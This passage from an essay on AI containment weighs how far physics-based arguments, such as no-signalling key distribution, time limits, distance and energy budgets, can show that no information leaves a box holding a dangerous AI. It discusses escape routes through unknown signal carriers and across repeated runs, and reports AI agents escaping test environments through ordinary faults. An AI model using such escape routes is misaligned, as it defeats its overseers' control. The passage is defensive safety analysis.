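A builder can't remove every physical assumption, but she may be able to rely on fewer. Cryptographers have done this with quantum key distribution, whose usual security proofs assume that quantum theory is correct. *No Signalling and Quantum Key Distribution* (Barrett, Hardy and Kent, 2005) describes a way for two people to share a secret key even if quantum theory is wrong and an eavesdropper can exploit the error. The scheme stays secure as long as the eavesdropper can't send signals faster than light.

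The two users, Alice and Bob, share many entangled pairs of particles. Each measures one particle from every pair, using a setting chosen at random from *N* settings arranged around a dial, and gets a 0 or a 1. Quantum theory predicts that when Alice and Bob choose the same or neighbouring settings, their results will almost always be opposite.

After measuring, they announce their settings, and their results for every pair except one that they measured with the same or neighbouring settings. If any of the announced pairs with such settings gave equal results, they start again. Otherwise, the remaining pair gives them one secret bit.

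Suppose the eavesdropper, Eve, had fixed all the results in advance. To pass the checks, a result must stay the same when Alice or Bob moves to the next setting. But after *N* moves around the dial, the setting is the first one again with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so the result must change somewhere. Results that Eve fixed separately for Alice's particles and Bob's must therefore fail at least a fraction 2/(3*N*) of the checks on average. With 100 settings, that is about 0.7% of the checks, whereas entangled particles would fail only about 0.016%.

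Eve could avoid those failures by making Alice's result depend on Bob's setting. But if she had fixed the results, Bob could then send Alice a message faster than light by changing his setting. Barrett and colleagues extend this reasoning to an eavesdropper who can predict the results only slightly better than chance, and show that Alice and Bob can make her advantage as small as they like by using more particles and settings.

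Quantum theory could be wrong even if signals can't travel faster than light, and faster-than-light signals could exist even if quantum theory is otherwise correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that a scheme is more trustworthy if either principle alone is enough to protect it than if it depends on just one of them. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same reason.

Guaranteeing security without assuming quantum theory has drawbacks. The original scheme needs a perfect quantum channel and uses a very large number of particles to produce one bit. *Device-independent quantum key distribution* (2010) describes its key rate as zero. According to *Device-independent quantum key distribution secure against collective attacks* (2009), later versions tolerated noise but were proved secure only against an eavesdropper who attacks each pair of particles separately. That paper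 goes back to assuming quantum theory, because nobody has a good reason to doubt it and the assumption allows better results.

The proof still assumes that information about Alice and Bob's measurements does not leak to Eve, which matters a great deal for containment. Barrett and colleagues consider a theory in which information about every measurement spreads outwards at the speed of light. Such a theory can be logically consistent, and nothing in it travels faster than light. If it were true and Eve could collect this information, Alice and Bob could not share a secret.

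Barrett and colleagues exclude this by assuming, as ordinary quantum key distribution does, that no information about what happens in the two laboratories reaches Eve. They write that cryptography would be pointless without secure laboratories. Someone building a box to contain an AI therefore can't use even this proof to show that no information leaves a closed room.

### Measures that need no list of carriers

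Some general principles apply even to signal carriers that nobody has discovered. One is that no signal can travel faster than light, but this gives little protection at practical distances, because a signal from a computer on the Moon could reach the Earth in about 1.3 seconds.

An energy budget like Cohen's limits how hard a system can push on the outside world, but it hardly limits how much information the system can send. At the thermal minimum energy per bit, 500 watts is enough to send about 1.7 × 10²³ bits per second.

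Distance also weakens signals. If a signal spreads equally in all directions and nothing replenishes it, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, whatever carries it. Moving the nearest sensitive equipment from 5 metres away to 500 would weaken the signal reaching it by a factor of 10,000. A narrow beam would not weaken in this way, but a computer would have to find some way to aim one.

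Limiting a system's running time limits how much it can send through any channel with a limited rate, including channels the builder doesn't know about. If she runs the system for an hour instead of a year, each such channel can carry about 1/8,760 as much. A short run also gives the system fewer chances to search. In the earlier example, where one instruction sequence in a billion works, an hour of trials gives about a 0.4% chance of success. The builder has to erase the system's memory between runs, or the system can continue its search where it stopped. She must also consider the combined risk of all the runs, because a few hundred hour-long runs of random trials would make success more likely than not.

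Other measures act on the system instead of the signal. davidad's condition on training data would keep the system from learning which universe it is in, and Cohen's episode-limited agent is meant to gain nothing from an escape. If these measures work, they lower the chance of harm even when the list of carriers is wrong. In the formula, they reduce *P*(X given not A) and leave *P*(not A) unchanged.

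Three of these measures that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it a thousandfold only if they failed independently. A system that can plan much further ahead than its builders realise might defeat a limit on time and a limit on motive together. We also can't use these measures to calculate how many bits can leave the box. They make an unknown channel harder to exploit, which is useful mainly in combination with walls that block the known ones.

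The builder can also ask other people to attack her reasoning. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the possible result is a global catastrophe, and recommends that someone play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk and another try to demonstrate it. The second team could find a badly described circuit or a mistake in a calculation. It would be unlikely to find a new physical law, so answering its criticisms would give the builder little evidence about the risk from unknown physics.

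### Ordinary failures

The table for the imaginary box leaves out the sandbox software and its operators, which would add to the risk. People make mistakes at rates far higher than any the table assumes for new physics. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which roughly 1 to 2% of hospital drug administrations had the wrong dose, and audits that found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets. A bug in a standard Java search routine went undetected for nine years.

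In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to the published accounts, the causes were conventional software and configuration faults, not unknown physics.

People can also fail to act on a danger they already understand. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Price recounts how, the day before the launch, engineers argued for hours that it was too dangerous, until managers overruled them. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. No one needed new physics to explain the difference, and a better calculation of how the seals should behave would not have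 helped if the managers had ignored it.

As builders remove ordinary faults, unknown laws will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. In the imaginary box, they would account for half of it only once all other risks combined had fallen to one in ten million per year. By Price's estimate, commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights. Airlines and regulators reached that level over decades, partly by investigating crashes and correcting their causes. The builder of a box for a dangerous system may not be able to learn this way, because the first serious failure could be the one she had to prevent.
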